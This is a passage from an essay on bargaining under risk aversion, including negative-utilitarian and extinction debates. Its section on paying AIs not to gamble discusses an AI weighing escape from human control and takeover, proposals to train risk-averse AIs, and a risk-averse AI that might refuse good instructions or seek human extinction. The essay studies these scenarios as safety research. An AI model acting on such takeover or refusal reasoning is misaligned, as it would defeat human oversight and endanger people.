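| 100 independent contests at even odds, all fought or all settled, A owns nothing else | 50 | about 49.9 |

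The last two rows limit the argument considerably. A side that is already rich has little to fear from losing one contest, and a side with many independent disputes can expect its wins and losses to average out, so neither would give up much for certainty. The insurance argument is strongest for a single contest over nearly everything a side has or hopes to have.

### Which side should carry the risk

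The economist Karl Borch worked out much of the theory of risk sharing by studying insurance companies that insure one another. His *Reciprocal Reinsurance Treaties* considers two companies negotiating a swap of risks. Neither has to accept a deal, no third company can take part, and both go without reinsurance if they fail to agree. Borch treats this as a case of the bargaining problem. A and B are in much the same position, except that their contest creates the risk they want to be rid of.

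A deal shares risk efficiently if it lies on the Pareto frontier. Borch (1985), in *A Theory of Insurance Premiums*, gives the condition for this. In every possible outcome,

w₁ × u₁′(y₁) = w₂ × u₂′(y₂)

where y is what a party receives, u′ is its marginal utility (the value to it of one more unit), and the w's are positive weights that stay the same across outcomes. In other words, the ratio between the two marginal utilities must not depend on what happens.

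The fight between A and B fails this test. An extra unit is worth little to A if it has won 100 and a great deal if it has won nothing, while its value to B is always the same. A would therefore promise B some units if A wins in return for some units if A loses. The ratio becomes constant only when A receives the same amount whoever would have won, which is a settlement.

The condition also covers a prize of uncertain size. If the prize could be 80 or 120, an efficient deal could pay the risk-averse A a flat 37 and leave the risk-neutral B with 43 or 83. As Borch puts it, the risk-neutral participants should carry all the risk. When both parties are risk-averse, they share it. If each party's risk aversion stays the same at every level of wealth, they divide any change in the total in proportion to their *risk tolerance*, the inverse of risk aversion. With tolerances of 30 and 10, the more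 tolerant party would take three-quarters of any unexpected gain or loss, or 30 units of a gain of 40.

*Efficiency in Pure-Exchange Economies with Risk-Averse Monetary Utilities* (2024) attributes the existence of risk-sharing markets to differences in people's risk aversion. In a contest, A and B can gain by settling even if they are equally cautious, because settling removes the risk. Insurers have to share risks, such as house fires, that exist whatever they do.

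None of this determines A's share. A flat 25, 37 or 50 satisfies Borch's condition, with different weights. As *Full Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Optimal Risk Sharing on an Infinite Menu* (2025) notes, the theory leaves infinitely many efficient rules. Market prices can determine which one applies if every possible claim has a price and many companies are trading, as Borch assumed in 1985. His earlier paper, *Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Market* (1962), found that a market whose members take the price as given will not in general share risk efficiently. The members have to negotiate, and Borch thought cooperative game theory was the best way to analyse how. Two rivals in a contest have no market price to refer to in any case.

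### Is one cautious side enough?

Tomasik credits the researcher Carl Shulman with pointing out that risk aversion encourages cooperation. He adds that even if only one side is risk-averse, "we tend to get very strong compromise tendencies." In his example, an insurer is roughly risk-neutral about a few million dollars but its customers are not, so both gain from an insurance policy.

The example of A and B supports part of this claim, because A's caution alone makes a deal possible. Whether the tendency is very strong depends on how much A would give up for certainty, and when A already has 1,000 units, it would give up less than 1. One side's caution also doesn't lower the minimum the other side will accept. B will still refuse anything below 50, however desperate A may be to avoid the fight.

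The claim is strongest for agents whose wants are small and quickly satisfied. Tomasik imagines egoists who each want one immortal copy of themselves, with perhaps a few backups. Suppose such an egoist needs 1 planet out of 100 and has a 10 percent chance of winning them all, while her risk-neutral rival will settle for 90. A deal can guarantee her everything she wants and still leave the rival as many as 99 planets. Tomasik suggests that egoists might bargain in groups, as people do with group insurance, to reduce the work of making so many separate deals.

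### Reducing suffering is not the same as avoiding risk

Tomasik includes negative utilitarians among his risk-averse groups because they need so few resources. But as the earlier coin-flips over suffering showed, an agent who minimises expected suffering gains nothing from certainty itself, so her attitude to resources depends on how they would affect suffering.

Suppose an agent who wants to minimize expected suffering is competing with a rival at even odds for 100 planets. The rival would create one unit of suffering on every planet it holds, and she would leave hers empty. Fighting leads to either no suffering or 100 units, an average of 50. An even split leads to 50 units for certain, which she considers equally bad. She will therefore accept no fewer than 50 planets, as any risk-neutral side would.

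Now suppose that research on 4 planets would reveal a way to halve the suffering on each of the rival's planets, and that the rival would use it because doing so requires no sacrifice. If she settles for those 4 planets, the other 96 produce 48 units of suffering. That is less than the 50 she expects from a fight, so she would accept the settlement. Tomasik's claim holds in this case because the first few planets provide most of the benefit. But it wouldn't hold if the rival ignored her findings.

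If she were also risk-averse about suffering, scoring it as minus the square of its amount, she would settle for about 30 planets even without the research.

Some agents who care only about suffering would rather fight than accept an even split. Suppose someone's sole aim is a universe with no suffering, and she sees no difference between 50 units and 100. The split guarantees that she fails, while the fight gives her a 50 percent chance of success, so she would turn down any settlement that left her rival even one planet to use as it liked. But she would accept a deal like the one open to the Preventers, in which the rival kept every planet on condition that it caused no suffering there.

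### Agents that prefer the contest

An agent has increasing returns to resources if each extra unit is worth more to it than the one before. Tomasik imagines an agent that values a happy brain at the square of the brain's size. Half the matter in the universe would be worth only a quarter as much to it as the whole, so it would prefer an even chance of everything to a guaranteed half. In a contest for 100 units at even odds, it would settle for no less than about 71.

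That rules out a deal with a risk-neutral rival, who needs 50. But a rival with square-root utility needs only 25, so the two requirements add up to about 96. A sufficiently cautious side can therefore settle with a side that likes gambling, but the cautious side keeps only 25 to 29 units.

Even two agents with increasing returns have no need to fight if each trusts the other to honor the result of a coin toss. Both prefer a toss for the whole prize to an even split, and they prefer the toss to a fight at the same odds if fighting would use up or destroy any resources.

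Tomasik thinks agents with increasing returns are rare. In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon considers agents who value copies of a particular genome up to a limit of n. If n is small, an agent will choose a guaranteed trillionth of the universe over a 10 percent chance of all of it, because the trillionth already provides all n copies. If n is as large as the universe could hold, the agent will take the gamble.

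A much larger n may make the agent cautious again. It then has reason to stake everything on a tiny chance that exotic physics would give access to vastly more resources. To do this, it needs to run physics experiments, and Salamon points out that its ability to run them doesn't grow in proportion to the share of the universe it controls. A guaranteed modest laboratory might be nearly as useful as a galaxy. The example is fanciful, but it shows that an agent with enormous ambitions can still have sharply diminishing returns to resources.

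### When the settlement feels like a loss

People who are cautious about gains often gamble to avoid a sure loss. Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory explains this by diminishing sensitivity, which means that the second $50 a person loses hurts less than the first. Loss aversion alone would not produce this effect. Someone who puts a high weight λ on losses but whose preferences are otherwise linear is indifferent between losing $50 for certain and an even chance of losing $100 or nothing, because λ multiplies the value of both options.

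A lawsuit shows how this can affect a settlement. Suppose a plaintiff claims $100 and has an even chance of winning at trial, and assume for the moment that trials are free. The plaintiff values a gain at its square root, and the defendant values a loss at minus its square root. If the plaintiff thinks of the money as a possible gain, he will accept $25 or more. The defendant sees any payment as a loss and will pay at most $25, because a sure loss of $25 feels as bad to her as the gamble of a trial. They can therefore settle only at exactly $25, a quarter of the claim.

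If the plaintiff instead regards the $100 as already his, he too is choosing between losses, since any settlement would give him less than that. He will not accept less than $75, and the defendant still won't pay more than $25, so they go to court. The odds and the money are the same as before, and only the plaintiff's reference point has changed. Legal costs would make a settlement possible only if a trial cost each of them at least $12.50. Two risk-neutral parties would gain from settling if a trial cost them anything at all.

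This example assumes that both parties are equally sensitive to losses and agree on the odds, but it suggests why the wording of an offer could matter. A mediator who persuades the plaintiff to compare offers with getting nothing, instead of with the full claim, lowers the least he will accept from $75 to $25.

In two experiments, Borges and Knetsch (1997, *Valuation of gains and losses, fairness and negotiation outcomes*) asked participants to act as arbitrators and choose the resolution they preferred for a series of conflicts. Some conflicts were about dividing gains and others about sharing responsibility for losses. The cases varied in whether a party bore direct costs (money out of pocket) or opportunity costs (gains it had to forgo). Participants gave far more weight to direct costs when deciding which terms were acceptable, although standard economics treats a dollar of either as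 equivalent.

Borges and Knetsch conclude that negotiators could use such findings to design better proposals. An offer that requires one side to forgo a future benefit may seem fairer than one that requires it to pay the same amount. However, the participants were judging other people's disputes, so their choices are evidence about which settlements seem fair to an outsider, not about whether the parties themselves would have gambled on a fight to avoid a certain loss.

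### Paying AIs not to gamble

Salamon applied the insurance argument to an AI with an 80 percent chance of escaping human control and taking over the universe. Its developers would shut it down if it tried and failed, but it would receive a reward if it cooperated. A sufficiently risk-averse AI would cooperate, provided the reward was likely enough.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes that companies train AIs to have this attitude to resources. It would be a safeguard in case an AI turned out misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its developers didn't intend. A risk-neutral AI with a 50 percent chance of a successful rebellion would want more than half the universe in return for cooperating. Thornley and MacAskill suggest aiming for the utility function

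u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future payments. An agent with this function has constant absolute risk aversion, so its caution doesn't fade as it grows richer or faces more gambles, as A's did in the table above. Its utility also never quite reaches 1, which means that the universe is hardly worth more to it than $1,000.

With this function, a deal is possible whenever the AI thinks it is more likely to be paid for cooperating than to succeed in rebelling. If it puts the chance of a successful rebellion at 50 percent and the chance that humans will honour their offer at 51 percent, an offer of about $394 is enough, which Thornley and MacAskill translate into a wage of roughly 10 cents a day. An AI with square-root utility is also risk-averse, but its utility has no upper limit, so under the same odds it would want about 96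 percent of the universe.

A very powerful AI might be almost certain of winning, in which case the condition fails. Thornley and MacAskill accept this, but expect weaker AIs to come first, and humans could pay these to reveal their misalignment or to help make later systems safe. An AI might also doubt that humans would pay, especially since humans control most of what it sees. Thornley and MacAskill therefore propose making real payments from the start, since promises of small sums are easy to keep and a record of keeping them builds trust. An outsider could not outbid humans by offering more if the AI trusted the outsider less, because the AI would take a 51 percent chance of $394 over a 50 percent chance of the universe, whoever was offering it.

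Thornley and MacAskill's proposal faces a harder problem with AIs that care about welfare. An AI that is risk-averse about human welfare might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good, because obeying would slightly raise the risk of a hellish future. It might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out something worse. Thornley and MacAskill reply that paying the AI lets it reduce the harm from any catastrophe, which makes it more willing to obey, but they concede that this doesn't fully solve the problem. They advise against combining this kind of risk aversion with the aim of maximising welfare without constraints.

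The scheme also depends on whether caution learned from small gambles carries over to enormous ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, on low-stakes choices and then tested it on hypothetical choices with astronomical stakes. Before training, it chose the safe "cooperate" option 2.45 percent of the time, according to the abstract on the ICML site. Training on worked answers raised this to about 65 percent. Mixing in questions with tied best answers gave 67 percent, and training on pairs of better and worse answers gave 46 percent. In a July 2026 preprint, Zhang and colleagues report higher figures of about 70, 70 and 52 percent, and judge the method not yet consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe. That seems right, since even at 70 percent the model fails to cooperate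 30 percent of the time.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) instead trained four models to behave like a risk-averse character described in writing. When they changed the format of the questions, their best versions of two Qwen models made the target choice 90 and 95 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 percent for the earlier methods. On two Gemma models, the earlier methods did as well or better. The training also unintentionally increased all four models' preference for short-term rewards.

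Without such training, current models are far less risk-averse than the target. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured the share of a gamble's expected value that a model would give up for certainty. For Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, this share rose from about 5 percent at the lowest stakes to roughly 15 percent at $10 million, while Qwen3 8B stayed close to risk-neutral throughout. An agent with Thornley and MacAskill's utility function would accept a guaranteed $70 instead of an even chance of $20 million or nothing.

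## What makes agreement costlier or impossible

Side payments, safeguards and settlements can secure agreement only if each side would accept the remaining risk in exchange for enough good. In the project example, the agent with k = 1,000 valued the safeguarded project at −5, slightly worse than no project. Its partner could have made the project acceptable by adding a little more than 5 units of good from elsewhere. No amount of added good would persuade an agent with a lexical view.

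### When goods don't compensate

Suppose a lexical agent opposes a project that would do h units of harm without safeguards and d units with them. If there is no deal, she blocks the project with probability p, and otherwise it goes ahead without safeguards. (Examples without a named source are again invented.) Fighting leads to an expected harm of h(1 − p), and the deal leads to d. The good that the project does never enters the comparison, so she accepts only if

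d ≤ h(1 − p), or equivalently p ≤ 1 − d/h

In the project example, h is 2 and d is 0.1, so she accepts if p is at most 0.95. Few agents have more than a 95% chance of stopping anything, so a lexical agent will often accept good safeguards without asking for more.

Agreement becomes harder when she is powerful. If p is 0.99, fighting leads to an expected harm of only 0.02, so she refuses the deal. Her partner, who values good minus bad, expects 0.98 from the fight and 94.9 from the deal, but promising her all of that gain in happiness would not change her mind. The partner has to offer less harm instead, either by improving the safeguards until the project does no more than 0.02 units of harm or by preventing 0.08 units of the same kind of harm somewhere else.

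Money can therefore still compensate her, because she can spend it on preventing harm. If a charity can prevent 0.08 units of harm for $10,000, then paying her $10,000 is enough.

An agent with a very high finite k may be no easier to deal with. At p = 0.99, an agent with k = 10,000 values fighting at −199 and the deal at −905. In principle, 706 units of good would compensate it for accepting the deal, but that is more than seven times what its partner stands to gain.

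The acceptance rule assumes that a lexical agent minimises expected harm, which is contestable. *The weight of suffering* (Mogensen 2022) mentions Michael Huemer's objection that lexical theories lead to absurd results once risk is involved. If the agent instead minimises the chance that any harm occurs, she will reject a deal that makes 0.1 units of harm certain whenever she has any chance of blocking the project. If she ignores very small probabilities, she will accept a deal that makes the harm unlikely enough. So a partner needs to know how she treats risk as well as which harms she thinks nothing can outweigh.

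Lexical views also differ on which harms no good can outweigh. For classical negative utilitarians, joy counts for nothing, so no amount of it can make up for even a headache. A lexical threshold view is less demanding. As Mogensen defines it, some kind of tortured life is so bad that adding even one makes the world worse, however many excellent lives are added with it. A partner could satisfy someone with this view by making sure that nobody's life falls below the threshold, and then compensate her for milder harms if she accepts that good can outweigh those.

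On a weaker version of the view, no amount of good can make up for some number m of tortured lives, perhaps billions. An agent who holds this version still can't consistently judge one tortured life acceptable in return for enough excellent lives, if the value of each bargain doesn't depend on what else exists. She would have to accept the same bargain again each time, and after m bargains she would have accepted what her view rules out. She can avoid the contradiction by saying that the single bargain is neither better nor worse than no deal, nor exactly as good, but this may leave her partner with no clear answer.

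Mogensen also shows how someone could arrive at a lexical threshold view without meaning to. Many people would agree that enough lives slightly below the level of being worth living could outweigh any number of excellent lives. Many would also agree that some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of those slightly bad ones. Given some standard assumptions about ranking populations, it follows that even a single tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad ones. Combined with the first claim, this means that no number of excellent lives can make up for one tortured life.

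Mogensen doesn't endorse this conclusion. One way to avoid it is to say that some lives are so good that they justify any number of slightly bad ones. This view gives certain goods the kind of priority that lexical agents give to certain harms. Someone who holds it could still make a deal with a lexical agent if their project could create the excellent lives without creating any tortured ones.

### One side's goal is the other side's risk

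Even agents who would accept some downside in exchange for enough upside may disagree about whether a whole future is worth having. Gloor's *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* illustrates this by comparing scenarios that all last equally long. In *business as usual*, life on Earth continues as it is, with its poverty, disease and factory farms, and nobody settles space. In *astronomical suffering*, space settlement fills the universe with minds that suffer, a tenth of them intensely. A *small paradise* is confined to Earth and an *astronomical paradise* spreads over many galaxies, both without any suffering. Gloor also mentions a *flawed paradise*, in which most lives are happy but about 1 percent are constantly miserable.

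The table gives each scenario invented amounts of good and bad, in millions of units.

| Scenario | Good | Bad | Value, k = 1 | Value, k = 100 | Value, k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomical suffering | 0 | 1 | −1 | −100 | −1,000 |
| Business as usual | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Small paradise | about 0 | 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Flawed paradise | 9.9 | 0.1 | 9.8 | −0.1 | −90.1 |
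| Astronomical paradise | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

All three agents would like an astronomical paradise. But for an agent with k = 1, almost everything at stake is the difference between business as usual and that paradise, while for agents with k = 100 or more, most of it is the difference between business as usual and astronomical suffering. One agent considers the flawed paradise nearly perfect, but another considers it a catastrophe.

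Now suppose settling space has a 90 percent chance of leading to an astronomical paradise and a 10 percent chance of leading to astronomical suffering. The agent with k = 1 values this gamble at 8.9 and wants to go ahead, while the agent with k = 100 values it at −1 and would rather stay on Earth. Their disagreement would grow if they also had different forecasts. Gloor guesses that something close to an astronomical paradise is about 40 times less likely than the wide range of futures in which space settlement produces much less happiness.

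Precautions could make the gamble acceptable to both. If they cut the chance of astronomical suffering from 10 percent to 0.5 percent and raised the chance of paradise by the same amount, the gamble would be worth about 9.9 with k = 1, about 9.5 with k = 100 and about 5 with k = 1,000. A lexical agent would still prefer to stay on Earth, but under the acceptance rule she would agree to careful expansion unless she had more than a 95 percent chance of preventing expansion altogether.

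Precautions might take a long time, but the upside-focused side would probably lose little by waiting. Gloor argues that a delay in settling space matters very little compared with the quality of what follows, unless it lasts for something like millions of years. The upside-focused side could therefore accept a delay in exchange for the other side accepting expansion. This bargain would fail if the precautions removed most of the happiness along with the suffering, or if the upside-focused side feared that the delay would become permanent.

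Survival is harder to bargain over because there is no obvious way to make extinction acceptable to both sides by adding safeguards. An upside-focused agent sees extinction as the loss of nearly everything of value. A downside-focused agent may agree that extinction would be terrible for those who die, but also see that it would prevent the worst futures humans might create.

Gloor's estimates suggest that the conflict is smaller than it looks. He thinks there is about an 80 to 93 percent chance that a large biological or nuclear catastrophe would only delay space settlement, since survivors would rebuild. Preventing all such catastrophes would therefore make settlement perhaps 10 to 20 percent more likely. It would also make the world more stable and avoid the risk that a rebuilt civilisation would have worse values or politics than ours. Gloor tentatively concludes that on downside-focused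 views these benefits don't fully offset the greater chance of settlement. AI is an exception. Both sides have a reason to prevent an AI from wiping out humanity, because that AI might itself expand into space and create suffering there.

Reducing other extinction risks is a natural thing to trade if it does slight and uncertain harm in the view of downside-focused altruists and enormous good in the view of upside-focused ones. Gloor considers it part of a fair compromise. He suggests that upside-focused altruists could put some effort into preventing suffering on a vast scale in return, and that downside-focused altruists should not increase extinction risks.

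### The world-destruction objection

A partner may still wonder what a downside-focused agent would do if she didn't need anyone's agreement. Philosophers know this worry as an objection to negative utilitarianism. If the only duty is to minimise suffering, then someone who could painlessly kill everyone ought to do it. According to Knutsson's *The world destruction argument* (2019), the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius raised this objection against his own view in 1955, and R. N. Smart published an English version in 1958.

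Knutsson replies that traditional utilitarianism, which weights happiness and suffering equally, has a similar problem. It implies that someone who could kill everyone and replace them with slightly happier beings ought to do so, even if the people killed were already living in paradise. He finds this more objectionable than killing to prevent something worse, which at least resembles putting a badly injured animal out of its misery. This is a good reason not to reject negative utilitarianism in favour of traditional utilitarianism, but it would do little to reassure a negotiating partner who wants to stay alive.

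Other replies appeal to consequences. Knutsson notes that negative utilitarians have strong tactical reasons to compromise and accommodate what others want. Humans might also reduce the suffering of wild animals, and if humans disappeared, another species might evolve, settle space and cause more suffering than humans would have. These arguments probably weaken the case for destruction in practice, but a partner would have to trust that they will still hold when the agent has much more power or information.

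An agent may be more reassuring if its ethics doesn't consist only of ranking outcomes. Mogensen points out that a lexical threshold view ranks populations but doesn't by itself settle what anyone ought to do. Someone can hold it and also believe that killing is wrong, or that we have independent reasons to preserve humanity. Gloor similarly describes a morality that combines care for those who suffer with a duty to respect other people's life goals. Häyry's *Exit Duty Generator* (2023) tries to avoid the supposed duty to end all sentient life by basing negative utilitarianism on needs rather than pleasure and pain.

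In the project example, an agent gained leverage from being willing to cancel the project, but if she were willing to end everyone's future, other people would have a reason to keep her away from power. They might refuse even a deal that was good for them if it left her stronger. She could remove that reason by adopting a rule against violence and keeping it even when she thought breaking it would reduce suffering, but only if others believed she would keep it.

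### Caution that favours extinction

An agent might prefer extinction without giving suffering any extra weight. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, considers agents who value pleasure minus pain, with k = 1, but use Buchak's rule for weighting worse outcomes. His model has four possible futures, with value measured in years of extraordinarily happy human life.

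| Future | Value | Probability if nobody intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long but mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | about 99 percent |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can do nothing, give to a Happy Future Fund, or give to a Quiet End Foundation, which works towards a peaceful, painless end to humanity. The fund lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the foundation raises it by the same amount. The chances of the other futures change in proportion. Measured by expected value, the fund does about a billion units of good and the foundation about a billion units of harm.

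Pettigrew then applies Buchak's formula with a risk function that raises p to a power. An agent with a power of 1.5 values a coin flip between 0 and 100 at about 35, so she is less cautious than the agent with r(p) = p², who valued it at 25. But an agent with a power above 1.5 ranks the Quiet End Foundation first and the Happy Future Fund last.

The ranking reverses because the formula sharply cuts the weight on a tiny chance of a good outcome and slightly raises the weight on a tiny chance of a bad one. At a power of 1.5, the weight on the long happy future falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 32 million, while the weight on the long miserable future rises from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 6.7 million. The miserable future is a hundred times less likely than the happy one but gets nearly five times the weight.

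Pettigrew goes further and argues that even people who don't mind risk may have to choose in this way on behalf of others. He imagines a climber leading a roped party of eight, of whom five want to risk a dangerous ascent and three would rather go down. He thinks the leader should go down, which suggests that people who decide for a group should give extra weight to its more cautious members. But he doesn't conclude that anyone should fund extinction. Many readers will take the result as a reason to reject the model's theory of value or its consequentialist ethics, but he remains agnostic.

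In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) dispute several steps. They think people who want the climber to go down are more naturally read as objecting to serious risks imposed without consent than as giving special weight to cautious attitudes, though Kowalczyk and Venkatesh don't claim that there is a duty to avoid such risks. They also point out that our choices affect which people will exist and how they feel about risk. In their example, a child born in your turbulent twenties would have an uncertain life and grow up cautious, while a different child born in your settled thirties would have a safe life and grow up to love risk. Either child's attitude to risk would have favoured having the other one.

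Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's most useful point for cooperation is that a cautious agent doesn't need extinction to avoid the miserable future, because she could work directly against its possible causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. Whatever her attitude to risk, a given reduction in the chance of a miserable future is better if it makes good or middling futures more likely rather than extinction. They also doubt that anyone could bring about a peaceful end to humanity, and think that attempts might make a miserable future more likely.

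In Pettigrew's example, the Happy Future Fund lowers the chance of extinction by a thousandth of its current level. Suppose another charity lowered the chance of the long miserable future by a thousandth and made the middling future more likely instead. By expected value, that would also be worth about a billion units, so a risk-neutral donor would be roughly indifferent between the two charities. The cautious donor would strongly prefer the second. The two donors could fund it together, if it exists and costs no more than the fund.

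### Promises about rare disasters

Agreements to prevent rare events are hard to verify by watching outcomes. Suppose safeguards cut the yearly chance of a disaster from 1 percent to 0.05 percent, and B initially thinks there is an even chance that A is using them. After 20 years without a disaster, B should be only about 55 percent confident that A is using the safeguards. Reaching 95 percent confidence would take roughly 300 years without a disaster.

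Disasters may be harder to judge if their sizes follow a power law, meaning that a few enormous events cause most of the damage. Gloor thinks this is a plausible but tentative model for risks of vast suffering. If it is right, we can learn little about the worst cases even from a long record without a third world war or a global dictatorship.

A broken promise also harms mainly the side that fears the disaster. In the project example, A values the project at 94.9 with the safeguards and 98 without them, so it would gain 3.1 units by secretly leaving them out. With k = 1,000, B's valuation would drop from −5 to −1,900.

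This doesn't mean that B has to be almost certain of A's honesty. If B fights, it blocks the project with probability p. If B signs, it gives up that chance and relies on A keeping its word, which happens with probability q. Signing is better for B only if

−5q − 1,900(1 − q) ≥ −1,900(1 − p)

which holds when q is at least very slightly greater than p. A weak agent, with a 10 percent chance of blocking the project, can sign even if it is only 11 percent confident that A will keep the agreement. If A cheats, B is no worse off than if it had fought and lost. A strong agent has a real veto to give up and needs much better evidence. For the lexical agent, the requirement is that q be at least about 1.05 times p, so an agent with a 90 percent chance of blocking the project needs to be about 95 percent sure of A.

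B can get better evidence by inspecting the safeguards themselves instead of waiting for a disaster. A penalty can also make cheating unprofitable, even if an inspection has only a 10 percent chance of catching A. The penalty would have to be more than 31 units, ten times what A would save by cheating. B could also keep the power to stop the project until A has passed the inspections.

The penalty has to be payable before a disaster, because afterwards A may not exist or may be unable to pay. A lexical agent also wouldn't regard any payment after a disaster as compensation unless she could use it to prevent an equal amount of harm elsewhere. Inspection also works better for a physical barrier than for a promise about how someone will behave in an emergency that may never happen.

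### Safeguards as a competitive handicap

Safeguards can put the side that keeps them at a growing disadvantage. Suppose two groups are settling space and start with equal territory. One doesn't care about suffering and grows by 10 percent per period, while the other takes precautions and grows by 9 percent. Even if neither group attacks the other or changes its values, the careful group controls about 29 percent of the total territory after 100 periods and about 1 percent after 500.

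Some people who think about the long-term future argue that, under this kind of competition, the agents who end up controlling the most territory will tend to care little about suffering. Agents who want happiness and don't mind suffering can expand as fast as possible, while agents who care about both have to spend time and resources on avoiding harm, and some may decide not to expand at all. This selection could happen between civilisations or within one, where a group racing to expand might push out members who keep asking it to slow down.

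This would mean that downside-focused agents become weaker bargainers over time. The careful group above would do better to negotiate at the start, when it holds half the territory. The other group knows it will be stronger later, so it has less reason to sign now or to keep the deal once its partner is weak.

The argument's most doubtful assumption is that care slows growth permanently. Some precautions take a lot of work once and little afterwards. In this model, if the careful group spends five periods designing machines that don't suffer and then grows by 10 percent per period, like the other group, it keeps about 38 percent of the territory indefinitely, whereas a permanently lower growth rate would leave it with almost none.

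Careful agents might also avoid the handicap by expanding first and thinking about their values later. That works for decisions about how to use distant galaxies, but not for harm caused by the expansion itself, such as wars with rivals or suffering in the minds that do the work. An agent who worries about these harms has to deal with them early. She may also have more to fear from losing control of her expansion, since a successor with different values could do what she wanted to prevent.

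Indifference to suffering may also have disadvantages. A group that nobody trusts may have fewer allies and fight more wars, and a society that suppresses criticism may be slow to correct its mistakes. The historical evidence seems mixed. People have extended moral concern to strangers while becoming richer and more powerful, but they have also built factory farms. I don't think we can infer much from either trend about a race between galaxies.

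The careful side's handicap disappears if every competitor must follow the same rules. If that isn't possible, the careful side could give others resources in exchange for adopting safeguards, as the Preventers did with 2 of their 50 galaxies. Both solutions are easier while the careful side still has something to offer and before distance makes enforcement impossible.

### Offers that make opposition stronger

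For people with *sacred values*, which they refuse to trade for material benefits, a bigger offer can be worse than a smaller one, contrary to the assumption made so far.

For *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. All participants opposed the compromises they were asked about. Some, whom the researchers called moral absolutists, also said that no benefit to their people could justify giving way. On at least one central issue, 46 percent of the settlers, 54 percent of the students and about 80 percent of the refugees took this position.

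Each participant saw one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. The basic version required a painful compromise, such as Israeli withdrawal from 99 percent of the West Bank or Palestinian surrender of sovereignty over East Jerusalem. The second added a material benefit, such as $1 billion a year for 100 years or a life free of violence. In the third, the other side also gave up something it held sacred, without making the deal materially better.

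As bargaining theory would predict, participants who weren't absolutists opposed the deal less when it came with a benefit. The benefit made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violent opposition, while a symbolic concession from the other side reduced both reactions. Israeli concessions roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust among the students, and Palestinian concessions cut the odds of strong support for violence among the settlers to about a quarter.

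The symbolic concessions didn't make participants more confident that the deal would be carried out peacefully, so they probably didn't work by making peace seem more likely. Ginges and colleagues suggest that people want both sides to suffer comparable losses. They also quote a Hamas spokesman, interviewed in 2006, who wanted an Israeli apology for 1948 before negotiating over the right of return. A retired Israeli general they quote wanted recognition of Israel's right to exist as a Jewish state before making a deal.

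These were answers to hypothetical offers, and what people say about violence in a survey may differ from what they would do or tolerate. In one test, the effect of symbolic concessions on the settlers' support for violence narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. But the design has an important advantage over earlier research. Atran and Axelrod's *Reframing Sacred Values* contrasts these random surveys with experiments by Tetlock and others on self-recruited American college students. In such experiments, people reacted with outrage when asked to trade a sacred value for a material reward, but could often accept trading one sacred value for another. Some researchers had concluded that such values were only "pseudosacred" and would give way if the stakes were high enough. In the later surveys, the issues were central to the participants' lives, and large material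 offers still backfired.

The pattern may extend beyond one conflict. Atran (Library of Social Science, 2018) reports that material incentives can also backfire among Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians. But all of this evidence comes from political and religious disputes, and I know of no comparable experiment on people who disagree about how to weigh suffering against happiness.

A lexical view and a sacred value call for different offers, though the other party may confuse them because both lead to a refusal that more goods can't reverse. Suppose a meat company offers an animal charity $10 million to stop opposing a new farm with better conditions. A director who wants only to minimise suffering would accept if the farm and the money together led to less suffering than continued opposition. The offer might make a director who regards animals' lives as sacred more hostile. The company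 might do better with her if it gave up something that matters to its own sense of what is right, for example by publicly admitting that its past treatment of animals was wrong.

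## How fear of loss changes the division of gains

Two sides that both want a deal still have to settle its terms, and the side that is more afraid of ending up without one usually gets the worse terms. Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, call this one of the most frequently quoted results in the bargaining literature. The proofs behind it are sound, but they cover fewer situations than the slogan suggests. In the cases below, neither side can change what happens if the talks fail. (The worked examples are invented, except where they use a named author's model.)

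### The cautious side gets less

Suppose A and B can divide a prize of 100 units if they agree, and both get nothing if they don't. B is risk-neutral. A's utility from x units is x^a, where a lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller a means more risk aversion. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two gains,

x^a × (100 − x)

Setting the derivative to zero gives a(100 − x) = x, so A's share is

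x = 100a/(1 + a)

If a = 1, A is risk-neutral too and gets 50. If a = 0.5 (square-root utility), she gets 33.3. If a = 0.25, she gets 20.

Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved the general version in 1981: replacing a bargainer with someone more averse to every risk always helps the opponent (as restated in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, Rausser and Simon, 2016). The theorem also holds for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, an alternative to the Nash solution that gives each side the same fraction of the most utility it could get. Under that rule, A with square-root utility would get 38.2.

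The reason lies in the risk of breakdown each side would run to get one more unit. At an even split, B would accept a risk of up to about 2 percent to get 51 instead of 50, while A would accept only about 1 percent, so B can push harder. As A's share shrinks, she has less to lose from a breakdown and B has more. When her share reaches 33.3, each would run a risk of about 1.5 percent, and B no longer has the advantage. Volij and Winter describe an equivalent definition of the Nash solution in similar terms. If one side would risk a breakdown to get a different deal, the other would run the same risk to keep the original one.

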